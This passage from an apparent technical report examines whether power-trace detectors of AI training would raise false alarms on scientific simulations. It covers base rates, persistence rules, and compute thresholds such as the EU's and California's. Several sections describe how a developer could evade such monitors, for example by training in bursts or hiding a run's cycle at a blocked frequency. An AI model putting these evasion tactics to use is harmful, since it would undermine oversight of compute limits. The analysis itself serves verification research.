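Kimpson and colleagues also tested three decision rules on loads they knew were not training. Two of the rules, a simple sum and a logistic regression (a fitted weighted sum), each combined several measurements of a recording, including the tracker's score. The third, a random forest, used the shape of the power trace. The researchers set each rule to misclassify 1% of inference recordings as training, then applied it to 200 five-minute recordings of each load.

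| Load | How the researchers simulated it | Share classified as training |
|---|---|---|
| Training that discards each update | Training model, unchanged | 100% |
| Gradient calculation without updates | Training model with much shallower dips | 97–100% |
| Non-AI kernel loop | Training model with half-second ramps between power levels | 100% |
| Power-controller cycle | Square wave at 0.4 Hz | 100% |
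| Inference requests in regular waves | Inference model, raised and lowered by half at 0.9 Hz | 100% |

These percentages are weak evidence about scientific computing. The kernel loop is the only load that represents non-AI programs, and the researchers made it by slightly altering their model of training. They had applied similar ramps, up to a second long, to training runs as one of the eight disguises, and the tracker detected all of those runs. Whether an alarm on such a smoothed signal counts as a success or an error therefore depends on whether the researchers labeled the signal as training or as a kernel loop.

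The researchers also fitted the rules only to training and inference, with no examples of non-AI work. In their model only training has a cycle, so the rules would classify any strongly periodic load as training. They built their inference model themselves and had not checked it against measured recordings. A rule fitted to examples of periodic non-AI work might separate some of it from training, for instance by the steady 0.4 Hz of the controller cycle.

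The controller cycle has a real counterpart on a single A100, where the chip's power management caused an oscillation at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. But the control test gave the cycle a swing of at least 255 watts on a chip with a peak of 850 watts, while elsewhere the researchers use 10 to 120 watts for the same oscillation. They also expect it to matter less at a large site, because the combined swing of N independent chips should grow roughly as √N, while a synchronised training cycle grows as N. On 10,000 chips, the controllers' cycle would be 100 times weaker relative to training than on one chip.

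### When two loads have the same trace

Kimpson and colleagues argue more generally that a detector that reads only the meter must flag two loads equally often if their power traces have the same statistical distribution, however sophisticated the detector is. The size of the power swings can't help, because power is the rate of operations times the energy per operation, and a program can match a training run's draw by doing lower-energy operations faster. Faster readings can't help either if the program performs every part of a training step and then discards the result.

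The argument is sound, but of the five loads in the table it applies strictly only to training that discards its updates, because the other four have traces that differ from those of training. Let d be the largest difference, over all sets of traces, between two loads' probabilities of producing a trace in the set. The rates at which a detector flags the two loads can differ by at most d. If d is zero, no detector can tell the loads apart. If d is 0.9, a detector that caught 95% of training could in principle have a false-positive rate as low as 5% on the other load.

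So the argument doesn't show that a climate model and a training run are indistinguishable. Scientists would have no reason to run the one load that matches a training run's power trace exactly. Whether a meter can tell the two apart depends on how closely their traces match, and finding that out requires measuring real codes.

### Measured cycles in scientific codes

A cycle falls in the search band if it repeats every 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. *Vendor-neutral and Production-grade Job Power Management in High Performance Computing*, by Kulshreshtha, Patki and colleagues, includes power traces from a single node of the Lassen supercomputer, with four Nvidia GPUs. The molecular dynamics code LAMMPS and a program that multiplies dense matrices both drew nearly constant power. Laghos, a fluid code that ran mostly on the CPU, had slight swings. Quicksilver, a small program that follows particles through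 matter, had a clear cycle. Its trace covers about 15 seconds and its settings list 40 steps, so if each step caused one cycle, the frequency was about 2.7 Hz. This is above the band, but aliasing could make such a cycle appear inside it.

However, the monitor in that study takes a reading every two seconds by default, which is too slow to capture any cycle above 0.25 Hz. Records from other machines have the same weakness. *Run your HPC jobs in Eco-Mode* (2024) uses readings taken every 20 seconds from the Marconi100 supercomputer. *Understanding Power and Energy Utilization in Large Scale Production Physics Simulation Codes* (2022) describes wall meters on the Sierra supercomputer that each cover 360 nodes and have a resolution of one second. ORNL, the laboratory that runs Frontier, published a power profile at one-second intervals for the machine's 2022 Linpack run, which drew 20.6 megawatts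 on average.

*Characterizing GPU Energy Usage in Exascale-Ready Portable Science Applications* (Godoy, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) reports GPU power readings taken as often as every millisecond for QMCPACK, which calculates the behaviour of electrons by random sampling, and the astrophysics code Castro. But the readings came from an Nvidia power counter that averages over one second, which cancels a 1 Hz cycle exactly, however often a program reads the counter. The traces do show slower changes, such as a rise in Castro's power as the simulation needed more cells in its finest grid.

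*Revealing Power, Energy and Thermal Dynamics of a 200PF Pre-Exascale Supercomputer* (Shin, Oles and colleagues, 2021) is the largest survey, covering 840,000 jobs on the Summit supercomputer in 2020. In 96.9% of jobs, power never rose or fell by more than 868 watts per node. But a node draws at most 2,300 watts, so a training run whose power fell by 30% in each step would also have stayed under that threshold. Among the jobs with larger swings, the most common period was about 200 seconds. The researchers used ten-second summaries, which can't show cycles shorter than 20 seconds. They also kept the original one-second readings from every node, and the spread within each ten-second window would at least limit how large a faster cycle could be.

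Two studies with faster readings show that scientific programs can have distinct power cycles. In *Evaluation of DVFS techniques on modern HPC processors and accelerators* (2017), a simulation alternates between two routines, and the one that does more arithmetic draws more GPU power. *DiG* (2018) recorded a computing node's power at high frequency while it ran Quantum ESPRESSO, an electronic-structure code. The spectrum had four more main peaks than that of an idle node. The test only demonstrated that programs have different spectra and did not explain the peaks.

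### Cycles that calculation predicts

Without suitable recordings of climate and lattice codes, one can still estimate how often their main phases repeat. A climate model that simulates Y years per day runs 365 × Y times faster than real time. Suppose it recalculates how sunlight and heat pass through the air once per simulated hour. This calculation is heavy, and many models do it less often than the rest. At five simulated years per day, it would happen every 3,600/1,825 ≈ 2 seconds, and at one year per day, about every 10 seconds.

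The lattice example on 512 chips applied its operator about 260 times a second, so a solve that needs 500 applications takes 1.9 seconds. Physicists often run many solves in a row, with other calculations in between. The number of applications changes a little from one solve to the next, which would make the cycle drift much as it does in training.

| Code | What repeats | Period | Frequency | In the band? |
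|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate model, 5 years per day | Hourly radiation calculation | 2.0 s | 0.51 Hz | Yes |
| Same | Output every 6 simulated hours | 12 s | 0.08 Hz | No |
| Molecular dynamics, 580 steps a second | Time step | 0.002 s | 580 Hz | No |
| Same | Saving positions every 1,000 steps | 1.7 s | 0.58 Hz | Yes |
| Same | Saving positions every 5,000 steps | 8.6 s | 0.12 Hz | No |
| Lattice solver | Solve of 500 applications | 1.9 s | 0.52 Hz | Yes |
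| Mixed-precision Linpack on Aurora | First step | 0.88 s | 1.1 Hz | Yes, for about 80 minutes |
| LSMS electronic structure | Iteration | Tens of seconds | Below 0.1 Hz | No |

Only the LSMS period comes from a power recording. The other rows show when a cycle would fall in the band if it changed the power, which it may not. Saving atom positions, for example, might interrupt the GPU too briefly to matter. But even a small swing could cause a false alarm, because the tracker compares each bin with the rest of the band, and a weak cycle can stand out if everything else is quiet. A job also doesn't need to fill the site to be detected, since the tracker detected every training run that accounted for only a fifth of the AI load.

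The band may also have to extend to lower frequencies. A training step of Llama 3.1 took 6.2 seconds, or 0.16 Hz, which is below the band, although overtones of that cycle would fall inside it. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) compares its simulated power with measured AI traces over 0.13 to 1 Hz. Kimpson and colleagues say a verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames. A lower limit of 0.13 Hz would admit cycles of up to 7.7 seconds, including the radiation calculation of a climate model that simulates two years per day.

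### Alarms without any cycle

A simulation may trigger the tracker even without a repeating cycle. Suppose a program's power jumps between two levels at irregular moments a few seconds apart. In the search band, this signal's strength falls roughly with the square of the frequency. The lowest bin is at 0.31 Hz and the median bin at 1 Hz, so the lowest is about ten times as strong as the median. A path that stayed in the lowest bin would score about ln 10 ≈ 2.3, or slightly less after random fluctuations. This is more than twice the example threshold of 0.91.

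The researchers' simulations would not have revealed this problem, because their inference model spreads its variation almost evenly over the band. Whether it arises in practice depends on how much other variation there is in the site's load. Large irregular jumps do occur at scientific sites. OLCF, which operated Summit, reports swings of up to 7 megawatts in less than a minute, sometimes many times within one job.

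A verifier could correct for the slope of the spectrum before looking for a line. It could instead set the threshold from the site's own recordings of work known not to be training, as Kimpson and colleagues recommend for any real deployment. That would raise the threshold at a site where simulations draw power erratically, so the tracker would probably miss more of the weaker training runs.

### A catalogue of known cycles

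Gravitational-wave researchers face a similar problem with equipment that produces noise at fixed frequencies. They keep a list of these frequencies and discard any candidate signal that matches one. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a verifier could do the same for each computing site. They note that the verifier needs access to the site to build the list, and that an operator who knows the list can move a training run to a listed frequency.

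*Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) is the closest precedent for recognising known programs this way. Copos and Peisert put one meter on a rack of 36 CPU nodes and recorded 12 scientific benchmark programs 50 times each. With other jobs running on the rack, up to 97% of the method's identifications of a program were correct, and it recognised up to 95% of that program's runs. The rack had no GPUs, each program always ran with the same input, and nobody tried to deceive the classifier. Copos and Peisert cite evidence that 10 to 50 applications make up 60 to 80% of the work at many centres, so a fairly short catalogue of programs might cover most of that work.

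Computing centres could collect the recordings with equipment they already have. According to *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes*, the counters on each Frontier node update ten times a second, which is fast enough for the whole search band. Adding the readings from all nodes in a job would approximate the job's contribution to a building's meter reading. Wang and colleagues provide measured traces of fine-tuning and inference for comparison, though their fine-tuning example uses only four GPUs.

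A list of frequencies works less well for scientific codes than for humming equipment. Doubling the speed of the climate model in the example would move its radiation cycle from 0.51 to 1.0 Hz, so one code could need several entries. If each entry blocked its own bin and one on either side, eight entries could block all 23 bins. A more selective list would record the period expected for a given code, input and number of chips, and would excuse a cycle only while that job was running. The verifier would then have to rely on the operator to say which job was running.

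Even a short list of blocked frequencies would give a dishonest developer somewhere to hide a training run. In the disguise tests, moving a run's frequency anywhere between 0.35 and 1.65 Hz did not help hide it, because the tracker searched the whole band. If some bins were blocked, the developer could choose a batch size that put the run's cycle in one of them.

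## How many alarms would be false at a centre that mostly runs simulations?

At the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari published, about half of the alarms on Perlmutter would be false if their detector classified each job once. The estimate is rough because it combines a keyword count of the machine's AI jobs with a false-positive rate that comes mostly from tests on AI inference. A centre that flagged a job after one suspicious 30-second window would raise far more false alarms, and could flag nearly every simulation lasting an hour or more.

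### How much of the work is AI

The base rate is hard to find because computing centres rarely sort their work into training and everything else. Researchers compete for time on the largest US machines. OLCF (2025) divides the hours at Oak Ridge into 60% for INCITE (the Department of Energy's programme for very large projects), 30% for the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), and 10% for the director to award. For 2026, OLCF counts 75 INCITE projects on Frontier, Aurora and Polaris, a smaller machine at Argonne. ALCF, Argonne's computing facility, counts 56 ALCC projects for the year that began in July 2025. Neither total separates AI from simulation.

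The project descriptions from INCITE (2026) give node-hours (one node-hour is one server working for one hour), but they class each project by scientific discipline, which doesn't show whether it combines simulation with AI training. One chemistry project has 1.3 million node-hours on Aurora to simulate how RNA binds metal ions and then train a foundation model (a general model for many later uses) on the results. Another has 1.2 million node-hours to build a database of reaction rates that could later help others develop AI, but its description mentions no training.

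The AI share of computing time depends heavily on whether one counts projects that mix AI with simulation. OLCF's announcement highlights ten INCITE projects with 10.1 million node-hours between them. Three are mainly AI (protein design from written prompts, weather ensembles from machine learning, and foundation models for materials) and have 18% of those hours. Two more, the RNA project and one on fusion plasma, mix AI with simulation and have another 25%. The AI share is therefore 18% without the mixed projects and 43% with them. The ten highlighted projects are a poor sample of all 75, and the weather project may mostly run models that are already trained, which is inference.

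NERSC, the centre that runs Perlmutter, reports its 2024 hours by the government office that sponsors the research, which has the same drawback. It also monitors which software libraries its users' Python programs load, and found more than 1,000 users of PyTorch, a common AI library, between May and November 2024. According to NERSC, four machine-learning libraries together accounted for less than 0.3% of the workload in 2017. AI use has clearly grown there, but AI's share of jobs or hours can't be worked out from a count of users.

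Cankur comes closest to a usable base rate. Between August and December 2023, 2.62% of the jobs on Perlmutter's GPU nodes were machine learning, judging by the keywords in their launch commands. These jobs used about 14% of the GPU-hours in the same comparison, because they averaged about 118 GPU-hours each and other jobs about 20. The comparison seems to cover only about 9,650 of the full data set's 345,154 jobs. The 2.62% also includes inference, and it includes hybrid jobs only if their commands contain one of the keywords.

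The result also depends on which chips the detector monitors. Chu, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Generic and ML Workloads in an HPC Datacenter*, studied Lisa, a Dutch national system, in 2022. Machine learning made up about 9% of submitted jobs but 39% of energy use. They classed every job on a GPU node as machine learning because over 90% of those jobs used software libraries that suggested it. But one of the libraries they mention is CUDA, Nvidia's general programming platform, which a GPU simulation would also load. If their classification is right, simulations at Lisa ran mostly on ordinary processors, where a GPU detector could not raise an alarm. Perlmutter's 2.62% already excludes jobs on nodes without GPUs.

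### Why a low base rate makes alarms unreliable

Bayes' rule combines the base rate b with the detection rate d and the false-positive rate f. It takes a simple form for odds:

odds that an alarm is correct = b/(1 − b) × d/f.

Rahman and Tajdari report a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. An alarm is therefore strong evidence, multiplying the odds that a job is training by about 32. But if one job in a hundred is training, an alarm raises the odds from 1:99 to about 1:3, so about three in four alarms are false.

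Suppose for now that the published rates apply to whole jobs. If a centre runs 10,000 jobs and 500 of them train a model, the detector catches about 495 of those and also flags 291 of the other 9,500, so 63% of its alarms are correct. If only 100 jobs train a model, it catches 99 and flags 303 others, so 25% of its alarms are correct. The number of false alarms barely changes because few jobs train a model in either case. Half of the alarms are false when the share of jobs that train a model is f/(d + f), or about 3%, where d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

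The table repeats the calculation for the shares above and counts all AI work as training unless it says otherwise.

| Share of training | Unit | Training per 10,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perlmutter, 2023 | Jobs | 262 | 259 | 298 | 47% |
| Perlmutter, if half of the AI jobs train | Jobs | 131 | 130 | 302 | 30% |
| Perlmutter, 2023 | GPU-hours | 1,400 | 1,385 | 263 | 84% |
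| INCITE highlights without hybrids | Node-hours | 1,800 | 1,780 | 251 | 88% |
| INCITE highlights with hybrids | Node-hours | 4,300 | 4,253 | 174 | 96% |

The Perlmutter rows differ so much because they use different base rates. If the detector judges each 30-second window separately, the base rate is the share of chip time spent on training, and about 84% of flagged windows contain training. For an inspector who has to follow up each flagged job, the base rate is the share of jobs that are training, and fewer than half of the flagged jobs would turn out to be training.

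Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.4% of their alarms were correct, but that figure depends on the mix of workloads in their test data. Their published rates imply that about 54% of the test windows came from training, which is a larger share than at any centre that mostly runs simulations.

The false-positive rate is even less certain than the base rate, since the rate for scientific programs alone could be anywhere from zero to about 25%. At 25%, the Perlmutter detector would raise about 2,430 false alarms per 10,000 jobs, and only 10% of its alarms would be correct. At zero, all of its alarms would be correct.

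*Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) gives a total for March 2025 that works out at about 2,440 jobs a day on Perlmutter. At the 2023 share of AI jobs, the detector would give staff about 73 false alarms and 63 correct ones to handle each day. The total leaves out jobs from staff accounts, which are often for maintenance and testing, so it probably excludes much of the burn-in work that most closely resembles training. A rule that covers only large runs would dismiss many correct alarms along with the false ones, because most of the correct ones would come from small models.

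### A rate per window is not a rate per job

The published rates apply to 30-second windows, not to whole jobs. A day contains 2,880 non-overlapping windows, so a false-alarm rate of 3.06% would produce about 88 false alarms per day of simulation. If one flagged window is enough to flag a job, and errors in different windows are independent, the chance that a simulation with n windows is never flagged is (1 − f)^n, where f is the false-alarm rate per window.

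Cankur and colleagues found that jobs on a single Perlmutter node last about 55 minutes on average, and that most sizes of multi-node job average about two hours. A 55-minute job has 110 windows on each chip. The chance that the detector flags none of them is 0.9694^110, or 3.3%, so it would flag 96.7% of such simulations. In the example with 500 training jobs, there would be about 9,190 false alarms and 500 correct ones. The positive predictive value would be about 5%, the same as the base rate, so an inspector would learn almost nothing from an alarm.

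For only 1% of 55-minute simulations to raise a false alarm, the false-alarm rate per window would have to be about 0.009%, more than 300 times lower than the published rate. Perlmutter's longest jobs last 48 hours and would need a rate about 50 times lower still.

One lattice project has 2 million node-hours on Aurora and 1 million on Frontier for 2026, according to INCITE. That is 360 million windows, even if each node produces only one window at a time. At a false-positive rate of 3.06%, the detector would flag 11 million of them, assuming it worked as well on Intel and AMD chips, which Rahman and Tajdari did not test. Without some way to combine windows, every large project would eventually trigger an alarm.

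### Requiring alarms to persist

A persistence rule raises an alarm only after several suspicious windows close together. Kimpson's rule of three flagged windows out of five is one version. A simpler version asks for k flagged windows in a row. With independent errors, a false streak starts when an unflagged window comes before k flagged ones, which has the probability (1 − f)f^k. The chance of at least one false streak in n windows is then approximately

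1 − e^(−n(1 − f)f^k)

for k of 2 or more. The table gives the share of simulations that would trigger a false alarm.

| Rule | 55-minute job | 24-hour job |
|---|---|---|
| Any flagged window | 97% | Practically 100% |
| 2 in a row | 9% | 93% |
| 3 in a row | 0.3% | 8% |
| 4 in a row | 0.01% | 0.2% |

The rule barely reduces detection of training runs. If the detector flags each training window 98.9% of the time, it flags any given four in a row 96% of the time, and an hour-long run contains many such sequences. The main drawback is a two-minute delay. Very short jobs go undetected, but they matter little for a rule about large training runs.

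But a rule that requires a fixed streak is easy to evade. A developer who knows that it needs four windows in a row could train for 90 seconds, run something harmless for 30, and repeat. Rahman and Tajdari tried a similar tactic in their last round, when they gave the simulated evader access to the previous round's classifier. The evader ran a copy of it, trained while the score stayed below 0.3, and switched to other work whenever the score rose. Tactics like this evaded the old classifier up to 94% of the time, but the retrained one caught them all.

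Counting flagged windows over the whole job would make it harder to hide training by doing it only part of the time. If errors were independent, a 55-minute simulation would have 3 or 4 of its 110 windows flagged, so a rule that required 22 flagged windows, a fifth of the total, would almost never flag it. The rule would still catch a developer who trained for three-quarters of the time and whose training windows mostly looked like training. A developer could respond by training less often, but the run would take longer.

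### Errors that cluster in one program

Persistence rules work this well only if errors are independent, and they probably are not. A simulation repeats the same loop for hours, so a classifier that mistakes one window for training will probably make the same mistake on the next window and on the scientist's next job. Other chips in the same job run the same loop, so their readings add little independent evidence.

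Errors can also be more common in one phase of a job. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested how well classifiers could identify the type of neural network from 60 seconds of GPU readings. One random forest was right 82% of the time on the first minute of a run and 93% on a minute from the middle. The researchers suggest that the first minute may look similar for all models because programs are still loading and preparing data. All the runs were AI training, so the study gives no false-positive rate for simulations, but its results suggest that a detector should ignore the start of a job or give it less weight.

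The next table shows how much clustering matters for 10,000 jobs, of which 262 are training jobs, matching Perlmutter's 2.62% share. Every row assumes that each job lasts 55 minutes, that the detector misclassifies 3.06% of non-training windows, that it needs four consecutive flagged windows, and that it catches every training job.

| Where the false windows come from | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
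|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all jobs | About 1 | Over 99% |
| Half spread evenly, half from programs the detector always flags | About 149 | 64% |
| All from programs the detector always flags | About 298 | 47% |

In the last row, requiring a longer streak would not help, because the detector flags every window of the affected jobs. A persistence rule can reduce the false-positive rate only to the share of jobs that run a consistently misclassified program. Rahman and Tajdari found that accuracy stayed nearly flat with longer windows, which suggests that the lower rows are more realistic.

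A centre's false-positive rate depends heavily on its most popular codes. The materials code VASP makes up at least a fifth of Perlmutter's GPU jobs. A detector is unlikely to mistake VASP for training, because VASP uses little memory, but one that did would raise about 2,000 false alarms per 10,000 jobs, and only about one alarm in nine would be correct. Adding recordings of VASP to the classifier's examples might then remove most of these false alarms. For a centre with a few dominant codes, testing those codes is more useful than lengthening the persistence rule.

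### Where to set the cut-off

The classifier gives each window a score between 0 and 1, and the operator sets the threshold above which a score triggers an alarm. The best threshold depends on the base rate, the harm C from a false alarm and the harm L from missing a training job. An alarm is worth raising when the probability of training is above C/(C + L).

Rahman and Tajdari gave training and non-training work equal total weight when they fitted the classifier. If its scores are accurate for that even mix, a score of s means the odds that the work is training are s/(1 − s). At a site where a share b of the work is training, those odds are multiplied by b/(1 − b). If a false alarm and a missed detection are equally bad, the cut-off is s = 1 − b, which is 0.5 for a cluster where half of the work is training and 0.97 for Perlmutter's jobs. The simulation centre should therefore require much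 stronger evidence than the evenly mixed cluster, even if both sites weigh errors the same way.

A stricter cut-off also misses more training. For 90% of Perlmutter's alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate per job would have to fall to about 0.3%, a tenth of the published rate. Rahman and Tajdari publish detection and false-positive rates for only one cut-off, so it is unknown how much detection would fall. An illustrative comparison between Perlmutter and a commercial AI cluster where half of 10,000 jobs are training could assume a fall from 98.9% to 80%.

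| | Perlmutter | Commercial AI cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Training jobs | 262 | 5,000 |
| Published rates: correct / false alarms | 259 / 298 | 4,945 / 153 |
| Stricter cut-off: correct / false alarms | 210 / 29 | 4,000 / 15 |
| Extra training jobs missed | 49 | 945 |
| False alarms avoided | 269 | 138 |

With the stricter cut-off, Perlmutter would avoid more than five false alarms for each extra training job it missed. The commercial cluster would miss about seven extra training jobs for each false alarm it avoided, so it should keep the looser cut-off unless a false alarm does far more harm than a missed job. The training jobs missed at a simulation centre are also likely to be less dangerous, since many would be modest research models, which is another reason for a strict cut-off there. However, a developer who wanted to hide a large run might then choose such a centre.

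Centres that allocate computing time competitively can set a separate base rate for each project. INCITE reviewers assess every proposal over four months, so a centre already knows roughly what each team plans to run. An alarm would be correct about 3% of the time on a lattice project where one job in a thousand trains a model, and 97% of the time on a foundation-model project where half the jobs do. The centre could require stronger evidence before acting on an alarm from the lattice project, as long as it could detect teams that misdescribed their work.

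Commercial clusters can also have a low base rate of training. Some only run finished models for customers, and an agreement could require certain sites to do so. An honest operator of such a site would run no training, so every alarm would be false. At a false-alarm rate of 3.06% per job, 10,000 inference jobs would produce 306 false alarms. The cut-off would therefore have to be as strict as at a simulation centre.

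## How much scientific work is large enough to reach a compute threshold?

Very few simulations perform enough arithmetic to reach a compute threshold. The lattice project with 3 million node-hours on Aurora and Frontier for 2026 probably needs about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below every threshold now in force. But a monitor that knew only how many chips the project used, and for how long, would estimate more than 10^25 FLOP. No scientific project described here reaches 10^26 FLOP by either count.

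Compute thresholds apply to training, so none of a simulation's compute legally counts toward them. Its size still matters because a detector may mistake it for training. Staff can dismiss the alarm without identifying the program if the job would fall below the threshold even as training.

### Thresholds in force and proposed

The lowest threshold in force is 10^23 FLOP, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use as one sign that a model is general-purpose, provided it can also generate language or turn text into images or video. The developer of such a model must provide documentation. Above 10^25 FLOP, *Article 51* of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and the developer must also assess risks and report serious incidents.

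California's law sets its threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including any later fine-tuning, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that the New York bill paired it with a dollar threshold. US Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, also used 10^26, but set the threshold at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as genes and proteins.

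Proposed treaties would set lower thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. For further training of existing models, the ban would start at 10^23. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists other proposals ranging from 10^21 (Miotti and Wasil) to 10^25 (the campaign group PauseAI). *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives a higher example, with a cap of 10^27 and registration above 10^25.

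The last column of the table shows how long a machine would take to reach each figure at a steady 10^18 FLOP per second. Aurora reached that speed on FP64 Linpack, and about 1,000 H100s would reach it at peak FP16 speed.

| Rule | FLOP | Consequence | Time at 10^18 FLOP a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's proposal | 10^21 | Global cap | 17 minutes |
| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring | 2.8 hours |
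| Same, further training of existing models | 10^23 | Ban | 28 hours |
| EU, general-purpose models | 10^23 | Documentation | 28 hours |
| US order 14110, biological sequences (rescinded) | 10^23 | Report to government | 28 hours |
| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Ban | 12 days |
| EU, models with systemic risk | 10^25 | Risk assessment, incident reports | 116 days |
| California and New York | 10^26 | Safety and transparency duties | 3.2 years |
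| US order 14110, all models (rescinded) | 10^26 | Report to government | 3.2 years |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | Cap | 32 years |

These thresholds can move in either direction. The Commission first proposed 10^22 for general-purpose models, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), then raised it tenfold because several of the smaller models in its examples came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it did not want to cover. California's legislature, by contrast, found that models behind the frontier may need further legislation, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Scher and colleagues set their thresholds below the compute used to train many current models because they expect better algorithms to make small training runs more capable.

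### Large simulations ranked by size

Computing centres publish node-hours far more often than FLOP, so comparing a simulation with a threshold usually means converting node-hours to FLOP. In Aurora's record runs, one node averaged about 1.1 × 10^14 FLOP a second on FP64 Linpack and 1.2 × 10^15 on the mixed-precision version. Simulations run much slower than either benchmark. In the 512-chip lattice example, each A100 does about 3.6 × 10^11 FLOP a second, roughly 4% of its FP64 peak. Applying 4% to Aurora's FP64 Linpack speed gives about 4.4 × 10^12 FLOP a second for a node running memory-limited code.

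The table uses this speed for three projects, treating a Frontier node like an Aurora node. The climate example is SCREAM, a US model of the global atmosphere with cells about 3 kilometres wide. Its developers reported 1.26 simulated years per day on 8,192 Frontier nodes in 2023, so ten simulated years would take about eight days. The fourth entry is a molecular dynamics simulation of a billion carbon atoms that a team led by the University of South Florida ran on 4,650 Summit nodes for 24 hours. The team reported speeds of up to 5 × 10^16 FLOP a second, so this entry doesn't need the 4% assumption.

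| Simulation | Node-hours | FLOP performed (estimate) | FLOP credited from chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice project, 2026 allocation | 3 million | 5 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| SCREAM, ten simulated years | 1.6 million | 2.5 × 10^22 | 6.9 × 10^24 |
| RNA and metal ions, 2026 allocation | 1.3 million | 2 × 10^22 | 5.7 × 10^24 |
| Carbon atoms on Summit | 112,000 | At most 4 × 10^21 | 3 × 10^23 |

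The last column is calculated as if every Aurora or Frontier node ran at Aurora's mixed-precision Linpack speed and every Summit GPU at its FP16 peak of about 125 trillion FLOP per second. The RNA project also trains a model, so part of its total is not simulation.

The arithmetic estimates could be off by a factor of several because no one has published FLOP counts for these allocations. If the projects ran at 12% of Linpack speed instead of 4%, the lattice project would pass 10^23, but the SCREAM and RNA projects would still fall short. Aurora's three-hour mixed-precision Linpack run performed 1.3 × 10^23 operations, more than twice as many as the lattice project probably will.

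Electronic-structure codes in FP16 are the exception, and a compute threshold is a weak safeguard against false alarms from them. The coronavirus protein simulation on Perlmutter ran above 10^18 FLOP a second, so it would have passed 10^22 FLOP in under three hours and 10^23 in a little over a day if it had run that long.

The next table turns the question round and shows how many Aurora node-hours a project needs to reach each threshold.

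| Threshold | Node-hours, counting arithmetic in a memory-limited code | Node-hours, counting chip time at mixed-precision speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 630,000 | 2,300 |
| 10^23 | 6.3 million | 23,000 |
| 10^24 | 63 million | 230,000 |
| 10^25 | 630 million | 2.3 million |
| 10^26 | 6.3 billion | 23 million |

Simulations fall below the 10^26 thresholds in California's and New York's rules under both counts. The ten INCITE projects that OLCF highlighted for 2026 total 10.1 million node-hours, less than half of what a single project would need to reach 10^26. Only a project as large as the lattice one would cross a 10^25 threshold, and only when counted by chip time.

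Below that, whether a project crosses a threshold depends almost entirely on how the monitor counts compute. The ten INCITE projects average about a million node-hours, so a count based on chip time would put a typical one above 10^24 operations, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. By the same count, 9,500 Aurora nodes would reach their monitoring threshold of 10^22 in about 14 minutes. If the monitor instead counted the arithmetic performed, a memory-limited project would need 630,000 node-hours to reach 10^22, and only very large allocations would cross that threshold.

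### Why chip-hours overcount

The European Commission gives developers a standard formula for estimating training compute from hardware,

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the average utilisation. In one worked example, a language model took 370,000 hours on H100s. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP a second and a utilisation of 50%, the formula gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

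A monitor could apply the same formula to any job. By that formula, 1,000 H100s at full utilisation perform 10^23 FLOP in 28 hours, whatever they run. The heat simulation does 0.5 FLOP per byte moved to or from memory. An H100's memory moves about 3,350 billion bytes a second, so each chip running the simulation can do at most 1.7 × 10^12 FLOP a second, and 1,000 of them can do at most 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP in 28 hours. The formula therefore overstates the arithmetic by a factor of about 590. For the lattice solver on A100s, the factor is about 870.

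Multiplying by a measured utilisation would barely improve the estimate. The Commission's guidelines describe U only as the average percentage of GPU utilisation, and by NVML's measure a simulation that waits on memory all day can register close to 100%. The Commission asks developers for estimates accurate to within 30%. That is reasonable for people who know that they are training a model and can check their estimate against its number of parameters and the length of its training text, but someone outside the program has neither number.

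Estimating FLOP from the activity of each type of arithmetic unit, as Cankur did for Perlmutter, would remove most of the error. For the heat simulation on an A100, the estimate would be at most about twice the true figure, instead of 400 times. The estimate for training would fall much less, because training keeps the tensor cores busy. But an inspector who distrusted the operator could not rely on the activity counters.

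That distrust is also the best argument for counting chip-hours. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of accounting in which a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, lets a verifier check parts of it, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to complete a forbidden training run. The verifier must consider what the unchecked chips could have done, so peak low-precision speed is the right figure. If the lattice project's team were lying about its work, its allocation could train a model with about 10^25 FLOP. A centre using this method would therefore need to have its simulations verified, or the verifier would count their full potential towards a possible violation.

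Number formats also affect the count, though by much less. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Scher and colleagues use either the raw number of operations or the FP16 equivalent, whichever is higher. They do not specify the conversion, but their measure of chip speed scales with the number of bits, which would make one FP64 operation count as four FP16 operations. If a monitor mistook an FP64 simulation for training, the simulation's total would then be four times as high as under the European rule. Californian law includes integer operations, which would raise the count for any program that does a lot of indexing or sorting.

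### When a simulation's arithmetic counts in law

The computing used for a simulation may count toward a legal threshold if the simulation's output becomes training data. For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission asks developers to count, as a general rule, all computing that contributed to a model's capabilities. This includes generating synthetic data, unless the data are publicly accessible. The Commission's instructions refer to the forward passes that produce the data, which suggests they mean text written by another model, so it is unclear whether a physics simulation counts. *Keep the Future Human* would also count the computing used to prepare data for fine-tuning.

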